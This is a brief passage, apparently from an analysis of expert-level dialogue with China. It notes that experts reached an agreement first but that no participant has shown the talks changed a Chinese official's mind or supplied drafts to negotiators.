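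The experts reached the agreement first, and they may have made it more familiar in Beijing. But no participant has publicly identified a Chinese official who changed his mind because of the talks, or a draft that the experts passed to the negotiators.
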